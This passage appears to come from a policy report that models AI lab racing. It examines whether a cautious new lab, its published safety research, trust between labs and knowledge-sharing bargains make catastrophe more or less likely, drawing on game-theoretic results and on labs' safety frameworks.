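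Estimating decisiveness would require evidence on how often labs with a lead of a given length stayed ahead. Gan fitted a value for it to an assumed racing speed. With that value, a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. Data on how quickly customers switch to a better model would help check the value for a commercial prize, but would help less for a contest over military or political power.

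The labs' best systems may not be public. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they deploy it. Hidden progress also makes it hard for a lab to know its own rank. In the example with no luck, an entrant with a capability of 1.5 that believed its nearest rival was at 0.9 would choose a safety level of 0.6. If the rival were actually at 1.4, the entrant would lose.

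## Whether rivals slow down when one lab does

When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down, carry on as before or speed up, depending on how large the prize is, how many labs are racing and what they can see of one another's work. The founders of a cautious lab usually hope that rivals will slow down too. Rivals do so in the commitment result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but other models give different answers.

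### How the size of the prize affects rivals

When one lab slows down in Gan's model, its rivals become more likely to win the prize. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But in a race of three or more, a small lead also becomes more useful to them, which is a reason to speed up. A month's lead adds most to a lab's chance of winning when that chance is one half.

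Suppose five equally matched labs each have a business worth 100 and compete for a prize worth 300. Each has a 20% chance of winning, so it has an expected payoff of 160 at stake. Finishing a month earlier would raise that payoff by 2.25%. If one lab slows down enough to raise the other four's chances to 22% each, they have more at stake, 166, but the gain from finishing a month earlier rises to 2.33%, so they speed up. If the prize were worth 2,000, the same slowdown would lower the gain from 4.80% to 4.77%, and the other four would slow down a little.

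For small changes from equal positions, Gan shows that rivals slow down when

Π/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2)

and speed up when Π/*B* is smaller. Here Π is the prize, *B* is one lab's business and *N* is the number of labs.

| Labs | Prize needed, as a multiple of one lab's business | Prize needed, as a share of all the labs have at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 15 | 75% |

With two labs, the rival always slows down when the other does, because its chance of winning rises above one half, where a small lead matters less. With more labs, each one starts further below one half, so it takes a larger prize to outweigh the attraction of a lead. If the prize is worth five times one lab's business, the other labs also slow down in a race of two or three, but speed up in a race of four or five. So a new lab that hopes to lead by example can, by adding a competitor, make rivals less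 likely to slow down when one lab does.

These reactions come only from the contest for the prize. In Gan's payoff, one lab's restraint makes everyone safer, but a rival's extra speed still cuts the chance of survival by the same proportion. Real labs might also take more risks because they feel safer, which the formula leaves out.

### What one lab achieves alone

Gan's main calibration has three labs and a prize worth three times one lab's business. This puts it exactly at the boundary, so a small amount of restraint by one lab has no effect on its rivals. Gan also calculates what happens when one lab spends far less of its compute on research than the 50% that racing labs spend.

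| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if a common rule held all three to the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In each of the last three rows, the lab achieves between 27% and 30% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. Its rivals slow down modestly, because with one lab nearly out of the race each of them wins almost half the time. If they had stayed at 50% while the restrained lab dropped to 0.06%, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61%. Their slowing down lowers it further, to 57%, and this further drop is about a quarter of the total reduction.

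The rest comes from the restrained lab adding almost no danger, which depends on Gan's assumption that each lab contributes a third of the hazard. If only the winner could cause a catastrophe and the labs kept the same speeds, the chance of catastrophe would be about 70%, since one of the two faster labs would nearly always win.

The relevant baseline for a new lab is the race without it. In the variant where each lab's hazard at a given speed is fixed, the chance of catastrophe is 55% with two labs and 57% with a third that does almost no capability research. In this model, a new lab can limit the harm it does by holding back, but it can't make the race safer than it was before the lab joined.

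### When labs can stop for good

Labs in Gan's model choose their speeds once and can't react to what they see. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two labs that watch each other. Each lab develops its technology at the same speed until it decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. A lab's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard depends on the more advanced technology and disappears once both labs have stopped.

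If each lab sees at once when the other stops, development in every equilibrium ends between two points. A lab compares the hazard with the rate at which further development would raise its profits. The lower point is where a monopolist, a lab whose rival never got started, would stop. The upper point is where the hazard equals the growth in profit that a lab would get by moving ahead of an equally advanced rival that stood still. A lab that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will not want to continue alone.

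These limits do not guarantee much safety. In one example, if the unit of time is a year, the hazard starts at 20% a year and grows at 40% a year. Moving ahead of a level rival raises profits at 80% a year, of which 30 points come from a larger market and 50 from taking a larger share of it. The monopolist would stop at the lower limit, after about 1.9 years, when the accumulated chance of catastrophe is 44%. The upper limit comes after about 3.5 years, when the hazard has also reached 80% a year, and by then the accumulated chance is 78%.

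Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for the upper limit extends to more than two labs. In the same example, the limit becomes 3.9 years with three labs and 4.3 years with five, because each lab has more of the market left to take from the others. The chance of catastrophe at the limit rises to 85% with three labs and 89% with five.

### Why slow news can keep a race going

Suppose a lab takes time to learn that its rival has stopped. Until then, the lab that stopped loses ground to the other, which may still cause a catastrophe. If the delay is long enough, a lab does better to race for as long as its rival races. Both then have a reason to race forever, and if they do, a catastrophe is certain. Stopping together is also an equilibrium, but neither lab can bring it about by stopping first.

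In another of their examples, the hazard is constant and a catastrophe takes a year on average to arrive. A lab's own development raises its profits at 50% a year, its rival's development lowers them at 25%, and the discount rate is 10%. If both stop now, each has a payoff of 10 times its current annual profit, compared with 1.18 times if they race forever. A lab that stops alone gets 1.07 times if its rival takes an average of 20 years to notice, and 1.38 times if it takes 10. Stopping alone is worthwhile if the average delay is below 15 years. The delay can be this long because the payoff from both stopping is so much larger than the payoff from racing that even a 6% chance of surviving until the rival notices is worth taking.

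When news travels faster than this, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium in the example. But each lab would still rather stop second, so both may go past the limit that would hold if they could observe each other perfectly. Fudenberg and Koh show that if news is fast enough, the expected overshoot is of the same order as the delay.

### How much trust stopping requires

In these results, both labs know that the other will stop once it sees a good reason to. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each lab may be of a kind that never stops, whatever its rival does. Trust, in this version, is the probability that a rival is willing to stop. With the same settings and an average delay of two years, their formulas give three regions:

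| Trust | What willing labs do |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | They race forever in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | They may stop together or race forever |
| Above 17% | They may stop together, and racing forever for certain is no longer an equilibrium |

In the middle region, a lab will stop if it expects its rival to stop at the same time, but it won't stop first. Above 17%, stopping first is worth the risk if the rival would otherwise keep racing. Some risk of endless racing can remain, but it falls quickly as trust rises. At 50% trust, the chance that two willing labs race forever is at most about 4%.

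The thresholds are this low because racing is so dangerous in the example. If a catastrophe took 20 months on average to occur instead of 12, labs would stop only if trust were at least about 38%, and there would be no middle region.

Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can also make things worse. When trust is about 8%, willing labs can stop together if the average delay in that news is more than about 2.3 years. If the delay is between seven months and 2.3 years, they race forever in every equilibrium, because each would rather keep going until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped, and faster news reduces the disadvantage of waiting. A lab gains by stopping first only when the delay is below seven months.

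A lab with a firm reputation for being willing to stop would change this. Fudenberg and Koh give both labs the same reputation, but their payoffs can also describe a race between a cautious lab that everyone trusts and a rival that few trust. The rival knows that the cautious lab will follow it, so by stopping first it expects 3.2 times its annual profit instead of 1.2. A rival that is willing to stop will therefore do so, even when it is trusted so little that two labs with its reputation would always race. The cautious lab's reputation has no effect on a rival of the kind that never stops. The cautious lab also needs to notice quickly that its rival has stopped, since the chance of a catastrophe before it notices is 67% with an average delay of two years and 8% with a delay of one month.

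But a new lab joins its rivals instead of replacing one of them, so each of the others has one more lab to trust. The trust model covers only two labs. As a rough extension, suppose that stopping first is worthwhile only if there is at least a 17% chance that all the other labs are willing to stop, and that each lab's willingness is independent of the others'. If every rival is equally likely to be willing, that likelihood must be at least 17% in a race of two, 42% in a race of three and 65% in a race of five.

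Two labs that trust each other at 25% could therefore stop. If a third lab arrives and they trust it at 60%, the chance that both of a lab's rivals are willing is only 15%, and neither of the original labs will go first. The newcomer prevents them from stopping even though it is more trustworthy than either of them. They would have to trust it at about 70% to still be able to stop. Even if they trusted it completely, the chance would be only 25%, because they would still trust each other no more than before.

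### When labs can pause and resume

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two labs that can pause and resume, choosing any speed from zero to full speed at every moment. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed fraction *g* of a lab's full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced lab is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a hazard even while the labs pause. Pacing means both labs stay level with the threshold.

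Suppose the threshold rises at half of a lab's full speed. A lab that develops at full speed raises its own profits at a rate *α* of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate *β* of 20%. If both labs race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*),

or 10 percentage points a year. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant rate below 10% a year, racing is worth the danger to them and pacing can't last. A lab that paces while its rival races gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*, or 20 points a year. Above a hazard of 20%, it would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does, so racing all the time is not an equilibrium. Between 10% and 20%, either pacing or racing can be. When the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an average that the authors call the effective hazard.

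In the pacing equilibrium, only the leader slows down until its rival catches up, so the leader has to give up its lead. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the rival does after catching up. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader whose rival will never stop racing gets about 1.5% less by pacing until the rival catches up than by racing immediately, so it races. If the rival would pace too once it caught up, the same slowdown would lead to lasting safety. An observer who saw only the months before the rival caught up could not tell which of the two was happening.

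Labs also have to slow down early enough. With a constant hazard of 15% a year and a discount rate of 30%, two equally advanced labs that are already above the threshold will pause only if the threshold reaches their level within about a year.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a lab can race in secret before its rival can respond. In the authors' version, each lab sees its rival's new capabilities only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed delay. Both labs keep to the pace until one sees that the other has broken it, and then race forever. With a delay of one year and the numbers above, a lab that cheats gains a lead equal to six months of full-speed development, and it keeps that lead after its rival finds out. The formulas give these limits on the delay:

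| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Longest delay at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 8% | Pacing cannot hold |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | 3.1 years |
| 20% or more | Any delay |

Pacing is therefore most fragile when the danger is only just large enough to justify it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay. Openness can make restraint harder in *Racing to Ruin*, but it never does in this model, because neither lab doubts that the other would pace if pacing were in its interest. But openness by one lab isn't enough, because a cautious lab that lets evaluators in prevents only its own cheating, and its rivals can still race in secret.

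The model also assumes that internal systems pose no danger until a lab deploys them. If they could cause harm earlier, a secret race would be more dangerous, though labs might be less willing to start one.

### Which game the labs are in

The title of the RAND report by Abraham and colleagues calls the race a prisoner's dilemma. Yet in their model of two countries, that is true only if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

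Here *x* is the chance that a careful country reaches AGI before one that accelerates, *A* and *B* are the payoffs from arriving first and second, and *c* is the loss to both if either accelerates. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating against a careful rival. If *c* is larger than that gain, the countries are in a trust game.

The opposing view is that the race is usually a trust game, because a catastrophe would be far worse than winning would be good. If holding back means nobody builds the technology, restraint is stable when the chance of catastrophe is above a certain threshold. That threshold is 50% when a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 1% when it is 99 times as bad.

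These positions are closer than they sound. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold in the no-build game is 10%. In the earlier RAND example, arriving first is worth 100 and restraint is stable if *c* is above 20, so if a catastrophe is a loss of 900, restraint becomes stable once acceleration adds about 2.2 percentage points of danger. The RAND threshold is lower because somebody always builds AGI in that model, so a careful country still has an even chance of being first and gives up less by holding back. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much danger racing adds and how much leaders want to win, neither of which can be determined from the models.

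Abraham and colleagues also let countries earn something from AI in each round before AGI arrives. If *c* is only 10, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 10 and a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, if the chance of AGI arriving in any round is 10%, careful development can still be stable as long as it earns at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it must earn at least 10 more. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer. It may also fail from the start, since a lab that develops faster will often earn more in the meantime.

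In all these games, a country still accelerates if it expects its rival to. A cautious lab in a trust game can therefore get its rivals to slow down only if its restraint convinces them that it will hold back, and they believe the other labs will too.

### What the labs have done

Labs have copied one another's safety documents, at least in outline. In an early edition of its comparison *common elements*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed three developers with detailed public commitments to manage severe risks: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, more than a dozen leading companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, later published such frameworks after signing the Seoul Commitments, voluntary promises made at a government summit in 2024.

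The copying was incomplete. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) noted that xAI's Grok 4 had filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, but found no public safety framework at three other companies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies, found that they tended to promise to develop precautions instead of specifying them in advance. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Such a framework takes up little of a lab's time, so the spread of these frameworks is weak evidence that rivals would match a long delay.

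Under some frameworks, a lab might also weaken its safeguards because a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their frameworks that they consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes a footnote in version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, that allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another lab reached or came close to a dangerous level of capability without adequate ones.

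A reasonable argument for such clauses is that a model's refusal to give dangerous help prevents little harm if anyone can already get that help from another model. But if every lab reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that standards could weaken collectively over time. Because the clauses refer to rivals with weaker safeguards, a careless entrant could trigger them. A cautious entrant can't reverse the weakening by example, since the less careful rivals are still there after it arrives.

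Anthropic cited its rivals' behaviour when it loosened its policy in February 2026. In September, Amodei called for labs to develop AI capabilities more slowly so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a narrower agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Anthropic's rivals had matched its words, but the accord is voluntary and sets no penalties or limits on speed. Gan therefore expects it not to slow the race, since each lab still gains as much by going faster.

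None of this proves that one lab's choices caused another's. Governments asked many companies for safety frameworks at the same time, so some would probably have published one without Anthropic's example. The labs also face similar customers, threats and political pressure, which could lead them to adopt the same practice independently. A lab that blames competition for relaxing a promise may be telling the truth, but a lab that wanted to save money would have reason to say the same. A clause that permits weaker safeguards doesn't show that any lab has used it.

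Better evidence would come from a case where a lab made a change that put it at a disadvantage and that its rivals did not expect, at a time when nothing else was pushing them to do the same. Researchers would also need to know how fast the rivals were working internally before and after the change, which they cannot learn from the rivals' published policies.

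## Whether the entrant's safety research makes other labs safer

A new lab can make its rivals' systems safer by publishing its safety research, even if it never wins the race. Economists call this benefit a spillover. It could offset the harm an extra competitor does, but rivals may respond by going faster or by doing less safety research of their own.

Some research reduces the safety tax, so that a given precaution slows a lab down less. A test for dangerous behaviour that takes a day instead of a month would do this. Other research makes every system less dangerous, however careless its maker is. Better vaccines, for example, would reduce the harm from any AI that helped someone build a biological weapon. These two kinds of research can have opposite effects in a race. The calculations in the next two subsections are this report's own, and most of them use the no-information case of the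 2013 model, in which labs don't know anyone's capability.

### When precautions get cheaper

In the original model, each unit of safety costs a lab one unit of speed, and the labs settle on a safety level of *μ*/(*en*). Suppose that research lowers the cost to *t* units of speed. A lab that cuts its safety by *ε* then gains only *tε* in speed, so the cut is less likely to turn a loss into a win, while the harm to the lab if it wins anyway is the same as before. In equilibrium,

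*s* = *μ*/(*ent*),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

When *e* and *μ* are both 1, the safety level is 0.5 with two labs and 0.33 with three. If the third lab's research cuts the safety tax by a third, the level returns to 0.5. In general, a lab that joins *n* others must bring *t* down to *n*/(*n* + 1) to offset its own arrival. The sixth lab needs to cut the tax by only a sixth, because its arrival does less harm than the third lab's.

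When the tax falls, the labs here add safety without going faster. Each gives up *ts* in speed, which equals *μ*/(*en*) whatever the tax is. The result is similar when all capabilities are public, though a third lab then has to cut the tax by about a quarter.

All this assumes that every lab uses the research. If the newcomer cuts its tax by a third but keeps the method secret, its safety level is 0.5 and its rivals' levels stay at 0.33. Each of the three labs is equally likely to win, so the risk of catastrophe is 61%. It would be 50% if the newcomer published the method and 67% if nobody had discovered it.

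### When every system gets safer

Now suppose that research multiplies every system's chance of causing a catastrophe by 1 − *k*, whatever precautions its maker takes. Two things change for a lab that is thinking of cutting its safety. The cut adds less danger than it used to, and winning is worth more because a win is more likely to be safe. Both make the cut more attractive. As long as the labs still take some precautions, the chance that the winner's system is safe becomes

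(1 − *k*)*μ*/(*en*),

which is lower than before the research.

With two labs, and with *e* and *μ* both at 1, the results are:

| Cut in every system's danger (*k*) | Labs' own safety level | Risk if labs had not reacted | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0.17 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 33% | 0 | 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 75% | 0 | 12.5% | 25% |

Research that removes a quarter of the danger raises the risk from 50% to 62.5%, because the labs drop most of their own precautions. The risk starts to fall only when the research removes more than a third of the danger, because by then the labs have no precautions left to drop. It falls below the original 50% only if the research removes more than half of the danger.

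Safety research can raise the risk even when luck affects who wins the race. When two equally capable labs race with an enmity of 1 and a decisiveness of 5, research that removes a quarter of the danger raises the risk from 60% to 70%.

If a third lab entered the race and published such a finding, its entry would raise the risk from 50% to 67%, and the finding would raise it further, to 75%. But this result assumes that labs can, and want to, trade precautions for speed at a constant rate. If they already race as fast as they can, the finding makes them safer.

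### Why labs take back some of the gain

People often take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three colleagues studied it in a 2022 working paper on the trade-off between safety and performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes an interactive version of their model. It starts with a scenario in which a breakthrough lets every company make its AI safer with little loss of performance. Several years later, the systems they deploy may be just as risky as before, because each company has used the extra safety to build more powerful AI in an effort to outdo its rivals.

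If companies are holding back performance somewhat, a small improvement in safety research may only encourage them to hold back less. This doesn't happen if they are already at a performance boundary, where going further would be prohibitively expensive. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may do most good when companies care little about safety, since such companies are probably at the boundary already. An entrant's research might therefore help more in a reckless industry than in a moderately careful one.

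In some versions of that model, a safety improvement raises the total risk, as it does in the table above. Modeling Cooperation calls this highly unlikely in practice, because it requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for deciding who wins. The calculation behind the table makes similar assumptions, so it shows what can happen but is not a forecast.

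Competition isn't necessary for risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* works through the case of a single lab that chooses how capable a system to deploy. If *S* is the amount of safety work and *C* is the system's capability, the chance of survival is exp(−*C*/*S*). Survival is worth *C* + *k* to the lab, where *k* now stands for how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The lab does best by choosing a capability of *S* − *k*, or zero if that is negative. With *k* at 1, the chance of catastrophe is:

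| Safety work | No limit on capability | Capability cannot exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 53% | 53% |
| 8 | 58% | 31% |
| 16 | 61% | 17% |

At first, safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, because the lab wouldn't deploy anything dangerous without it. Once the lab has little to gain from taking more risk, further safety work makes a catastrophe less likely. *Notes on risk compensation* uses the example of aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes did, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But once planes were safe enough for wide use, further work made each flight much safer, since airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly.

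In a discussion of that essay, one commenter doubted that AI companies are holding back much for safety. If they aren't, they have no restraint to give up, and safety work is simply good. The commenter added that much current safety research also helps people agree on how large the risks are. Such agreement would be valuable if compensation is a problem, because it would make the most optimistic developer less likely to press ahead alone. The essay's author largely agreed that companies show little restraint now, but thought this could change once they can build systems that could bring enormous benefits and carry large risks.

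The effect of safety research also depends on which kind of system it makes safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives an example with two states, one with a head start, and an enmity of 0.3 between them. The weaker but better understood version of the technology always carries a 5% danger. When the most powerful version's danger is above about 20%, neither state deploys it in the safest equilibrium. Between about 17% and 20%, the trailing state still waits. Below 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can, so research that lowers its danger from 21% to 16% can make a disaster more likely. Once the danger is low enough, reducing it further always helps.

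That point comes sooner when enmity is high, because states that are desperate to win are already taking the risk. It would be safer to improve the weaker version, because that gives states less reason to switch to the powerful one. *Notes on risk compensation* similarly recommends favouring research that improves the safety of systems that labs were going to deploy anyway, without making it equally attractive to deploy the ones they were holding back.

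### Compute prices and the safety tax

Labs can also pay for safety with money instead of speed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy as much compute as they like and divide it between performance and safety. The odds that a lab doesn't cause a disaster are

*A* × (safety compute)^*α* / (performance)^*θ*,

and its performance is

*B* × (performance compute)^*β*.

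Here *θ* is the safety tax. A 1% rise in performance lowers the odds of safety by about *θ*%, so a high *θ* means more powerful systems are much harder to make safe.

Jensen and his co-authors find that cheaper compute makes a race between identical labs more dangerous exactly when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, that threshold is 1. Suppose a lab's odds of safety are 4 to 1, which is a 20% danger, and it buys four times as much compute for each purpose. With a *θ* of 2, its odds fall to 2 to 1 and the danger rises to 33%. With a *θ* of 0.5, the danger falls to 15%. An entrant whose research lowered *θ* from 2 to 0.5 would therefore make existing systems safer and also cause cheaper compute to reduce the danger instead of increasing it.

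The research could instead raise *A*, which measures how much safety the labs get from their safety compute. If disasters are already unlikely and the labs keep spending the same amount, doubling *A* halves the danger. But the equations imply that the labs would spend less on safety, and with an *α* of 0.5 the danger would fall by only about 37%. The labs would keep the money they save and hardly change their spending on performance, so the offset is much smaller than in the race where labs trade precautions for speed.

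Jensen and colleagues also consider whether an outsider should give one lab cheaper compute, as cloud providers do for some AI companies. A large enough discount makes a disaster as unlikely as the outsider wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured lab can spend freely on safety. This assumes the lab values performance only as a way to win. A smaller discount can make the race more dangerous.

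Helping a cautious lab, meaning one that believes safety is hard to achieve, has mixed results. When only the winner can cause a disaster and the labs' beliefs are far enough apart, a discount for the cautious lab is better than the same discount for its rival. If the cautious lab is only somewhat more worried than its rival, helping it often reduces safety, because the rival cuts corners to keep up. These findings come from solving the model numerically at many settings, not from proofs. They suggest that a donor should not assume that a general subsidy to the more cautious lab will have the same effect as funding safety research.

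### How much of the gain survives in a calibrated race

In the models so far, labs may offset none, some or all of a safety improvement by taking more risk. Gan quantifies this with the calibrated takeoff model. The next table shows what happens to three racing labs if the same amount of safety research produces knowledge faster.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at unchanged speed | Share of compute that labs then spend on capability research | Risk after labs react |
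|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 44% |

When safety research improves, labs speed up because a month of delay removes less danger but lowers their chance of winning the prize by as much as before. In this calibration, the speedup cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit of better safety research, so most of it remains.

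A third lab could offset the risk it adds by joining the race if it made every lab's safety research more productive, but the improvement would have to be large. Safety research would have to be between 1.5 and 2 times as productive to bring the risk back down from 75% to 53%, the level in a two-lab race.

Gan also raises the share of compute that every lab spends on safety research from 5% to 25%. Because of diminishing returns, five times the compute produces knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. The labs put all their remaining compute into capability research, leaving none for customers, and the risk falls to 53.6%. If they kept the same speed, it would fall to about 46%, based on interpolation between the rows of the table. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1%.

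Gan uses these figures to judge the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits. The audits could lead labs to do more safety research or make that research more effective. But even if labs gave safety research five times the share of compute, the risk would stay above 50% in the main calibration, because the accord doesn't limit speed. A law that made the same controls compulsory would have the same weakness. The signatories will also meet regularly to set safety standards, which could help good methods spread. But the accord doesn't require them to publish their audit results, and Gan's model doesn't measure how well the audits would work.

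A safety share of 25% is high, but others have set or proposed similar goals. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

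In that paper, Gan also shows how much safety research could reduce the risk if the labs did not speed up. A regulator moves compute from customers to safety research in a single lab, mostly early in the takeoff, and keeps every advance in capability on its original date. The risk falls from 75% to 51%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of services at the takeoff period's average level. Early research is more valuable because the knowledge protects against everything that comes later. For the same reason, an entrant that publishes a method at the start of the takeoff helps its rivals more than one that publishes it near the end.

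### Free-riding on the entrant's work

Rivals may also respond to an entrant's safety research by doing less of their own. *Notes on risk compensation* calls this crowding out and distinguishes it from risk compensation, in which labs build more dangerous systems. The two can happen together if a lab moves its safety researchers to work on capabilities.

Suppose two labs share all their safety findings, and each is willing to pay for more research until there are 100 safety researchers across all labs. They employ 50 each. A new lab then arrives, employs 40 safety researchers and publishes their work. The original labs each cut their safety team to 30, which keeps the total at 100, and can move the other 40 people to work on speed. The new lab raises the total only if it employs more than 100 safety researchers itself.

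That example makes free-riding look easier than it is. A lab often needs its own experts to understand a published method and adapt it to its systems, so outside research can make a safety team more useful. Free-riding is most likely when the finding is ready to use, such as a finished set of tests. It is less likely when the finding reveals a problem that each lab has to fix for itself, because a lab may hire more people to do so.

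An entrant could crowd out less of its rivals' safety research by working on problems they would never pay anyone to solve. These might include dangers that fall mainly on the public, which a lab has little reason of its own to reduce. However, rivals may be less interested in using this work.

### Publishing capability findings

Publishing findings about how to make AI more capable, by contrast, can make the race less safe. In the public-information case of the 2013 model, if the leader publishes findings that let its nearest rival close half the gap, the safety level the leader can maintain also falls by half, unless its lead was very large. A leading lab that wants to make the race safer should therefore share its safety findings but not its capability findings.

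Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about an industry in which every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. No lab can then get ahead, so none can win the prize by racing. Each lab's research also moves all the others forward. When a lab weighs the danger against its own benefit from finishing sooner, it chooses the same pace as the labs would under a common rule. In the main calibration, that pace carries a 6% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

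These results differ because labs get ahead in different ways in the two models. In the 2013 model, a lab can still beat equally capable rivals by dropping precautions, so closing the capability gap makes the race more dangerous. In Gan's model, labs can get ahead only through capability research, and each spends a fixed share of its compute on safety. If labs that shared all their findings could still beat one another by testing less before a release, some of the competition between them would return.

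Gan also notes that publication falls short of the ideal when labs publish late, keep some research private, or help foreign rivals that publish nothing in return. At Gan's value for decisiveness, even a three-month delay would multiply a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 1.25. The result also requires every lab to take part. If the entrant were the only lab to publish its capability findings, it would speed up its rivals without removing their reason to race.

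A lab may also be able to do more for safety by keeping its capability research secret. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that capability research can increase the safety budget of a reasonable developer in a hurry, since a developer with a better system can give up more of that system's usefulness for safety. But capability findings also spread through products and through staff who change jobs. If rivals quickly catch up, the developer will feel pressure to use its gains for speed instead.

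Some safety findings can't be published without also helping capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models more reliable. *Notes on risk compensation* observes that this may also make labs comfortable releasing more capable models. Gan notes that outsiders find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, which makes a rule about either difficult to enforce.

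States face a similar problem when they consider cooperating with rivals. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue that the benefits of cooperating on AI safety and the risks to national security both depend on the area. A cautious lab could similarly ask how much each finding would help a rival avoid an accident and how much it would help the rival go faster.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

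A leader could offer its knowledge to a rival in exchange for the rival's agreement to stop racing. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model such a bargain between two states trying to develop transformative AI, meaning a breakthrough that changes the balance between them. Each state can do research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes a failure that harms both. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same.

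Both states can gain from this agreement. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard receives a steady supply of technology that the leader has already tested, without paying for research. Failures are also fewer because only one state is experimenting. If either side breaks the agreement, both go back to racing.

The leader could pay the laggard in money, but the two would find it hard to trust each other. A laggard paid in one lump sum could carry on racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once the laggard could no longer catch up, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its promise.

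The bargain may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the leader and the laggard reach an agreement only when they are two discoveries apart. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. At a gap of three or more, the leader prefers not to share because the laggard is little threat. When early discoveries bring little benefit by themselves, the gap has no upper limit, since a laggard that is far enough behind gives up. When early discoveries are valuable enough, no gap makes an agreement possible.

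Stafford and Trager compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear technology. They report that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have. The treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries also rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. Some critics think the civilian help has spread weapons technology.

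The model leaves out investment in safety, though Stafford and Trager expect that a state with no rival would face less pressure to cut corners. They also show that the bargain can work when neither side can observe the other perfectly. A little cheating by the laggard might help, because the chance to cheat makes it more willing to agree.

A cautious entrant in the lead could offer the lab behind it a similar deal. But the model has only two players, and in a larger industry the leader would have to make a deal with every lab that could still catch up. If leaders regularly rewarded laggards for stopping, people would have a new reason to found labs. And an agreement between companies not to compete might break competition law, even if it made the race safer.

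### How much published work rivals adopt

The case for an entrant's research depends on how many rivals use it. In the three-lab race above, with *e* and *μ* both at 1, the cut in the safety tax that would make up for the third lab's arrival is:

| Labs that use the finding | Cut needed in their safety tax |
|---|---|
| All three | 33% |
| The entrant and one rival | 43% |
| Only the entrant | 60% |

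Researchers could measure how much published work rivals adopt by listing the methods that one lab published first, then finding out which rivals now use them and how long each took to start. Technical reports would provide some of this information, but labs don't always describe their methods in full, so researchers would also need access to staff or auditors.
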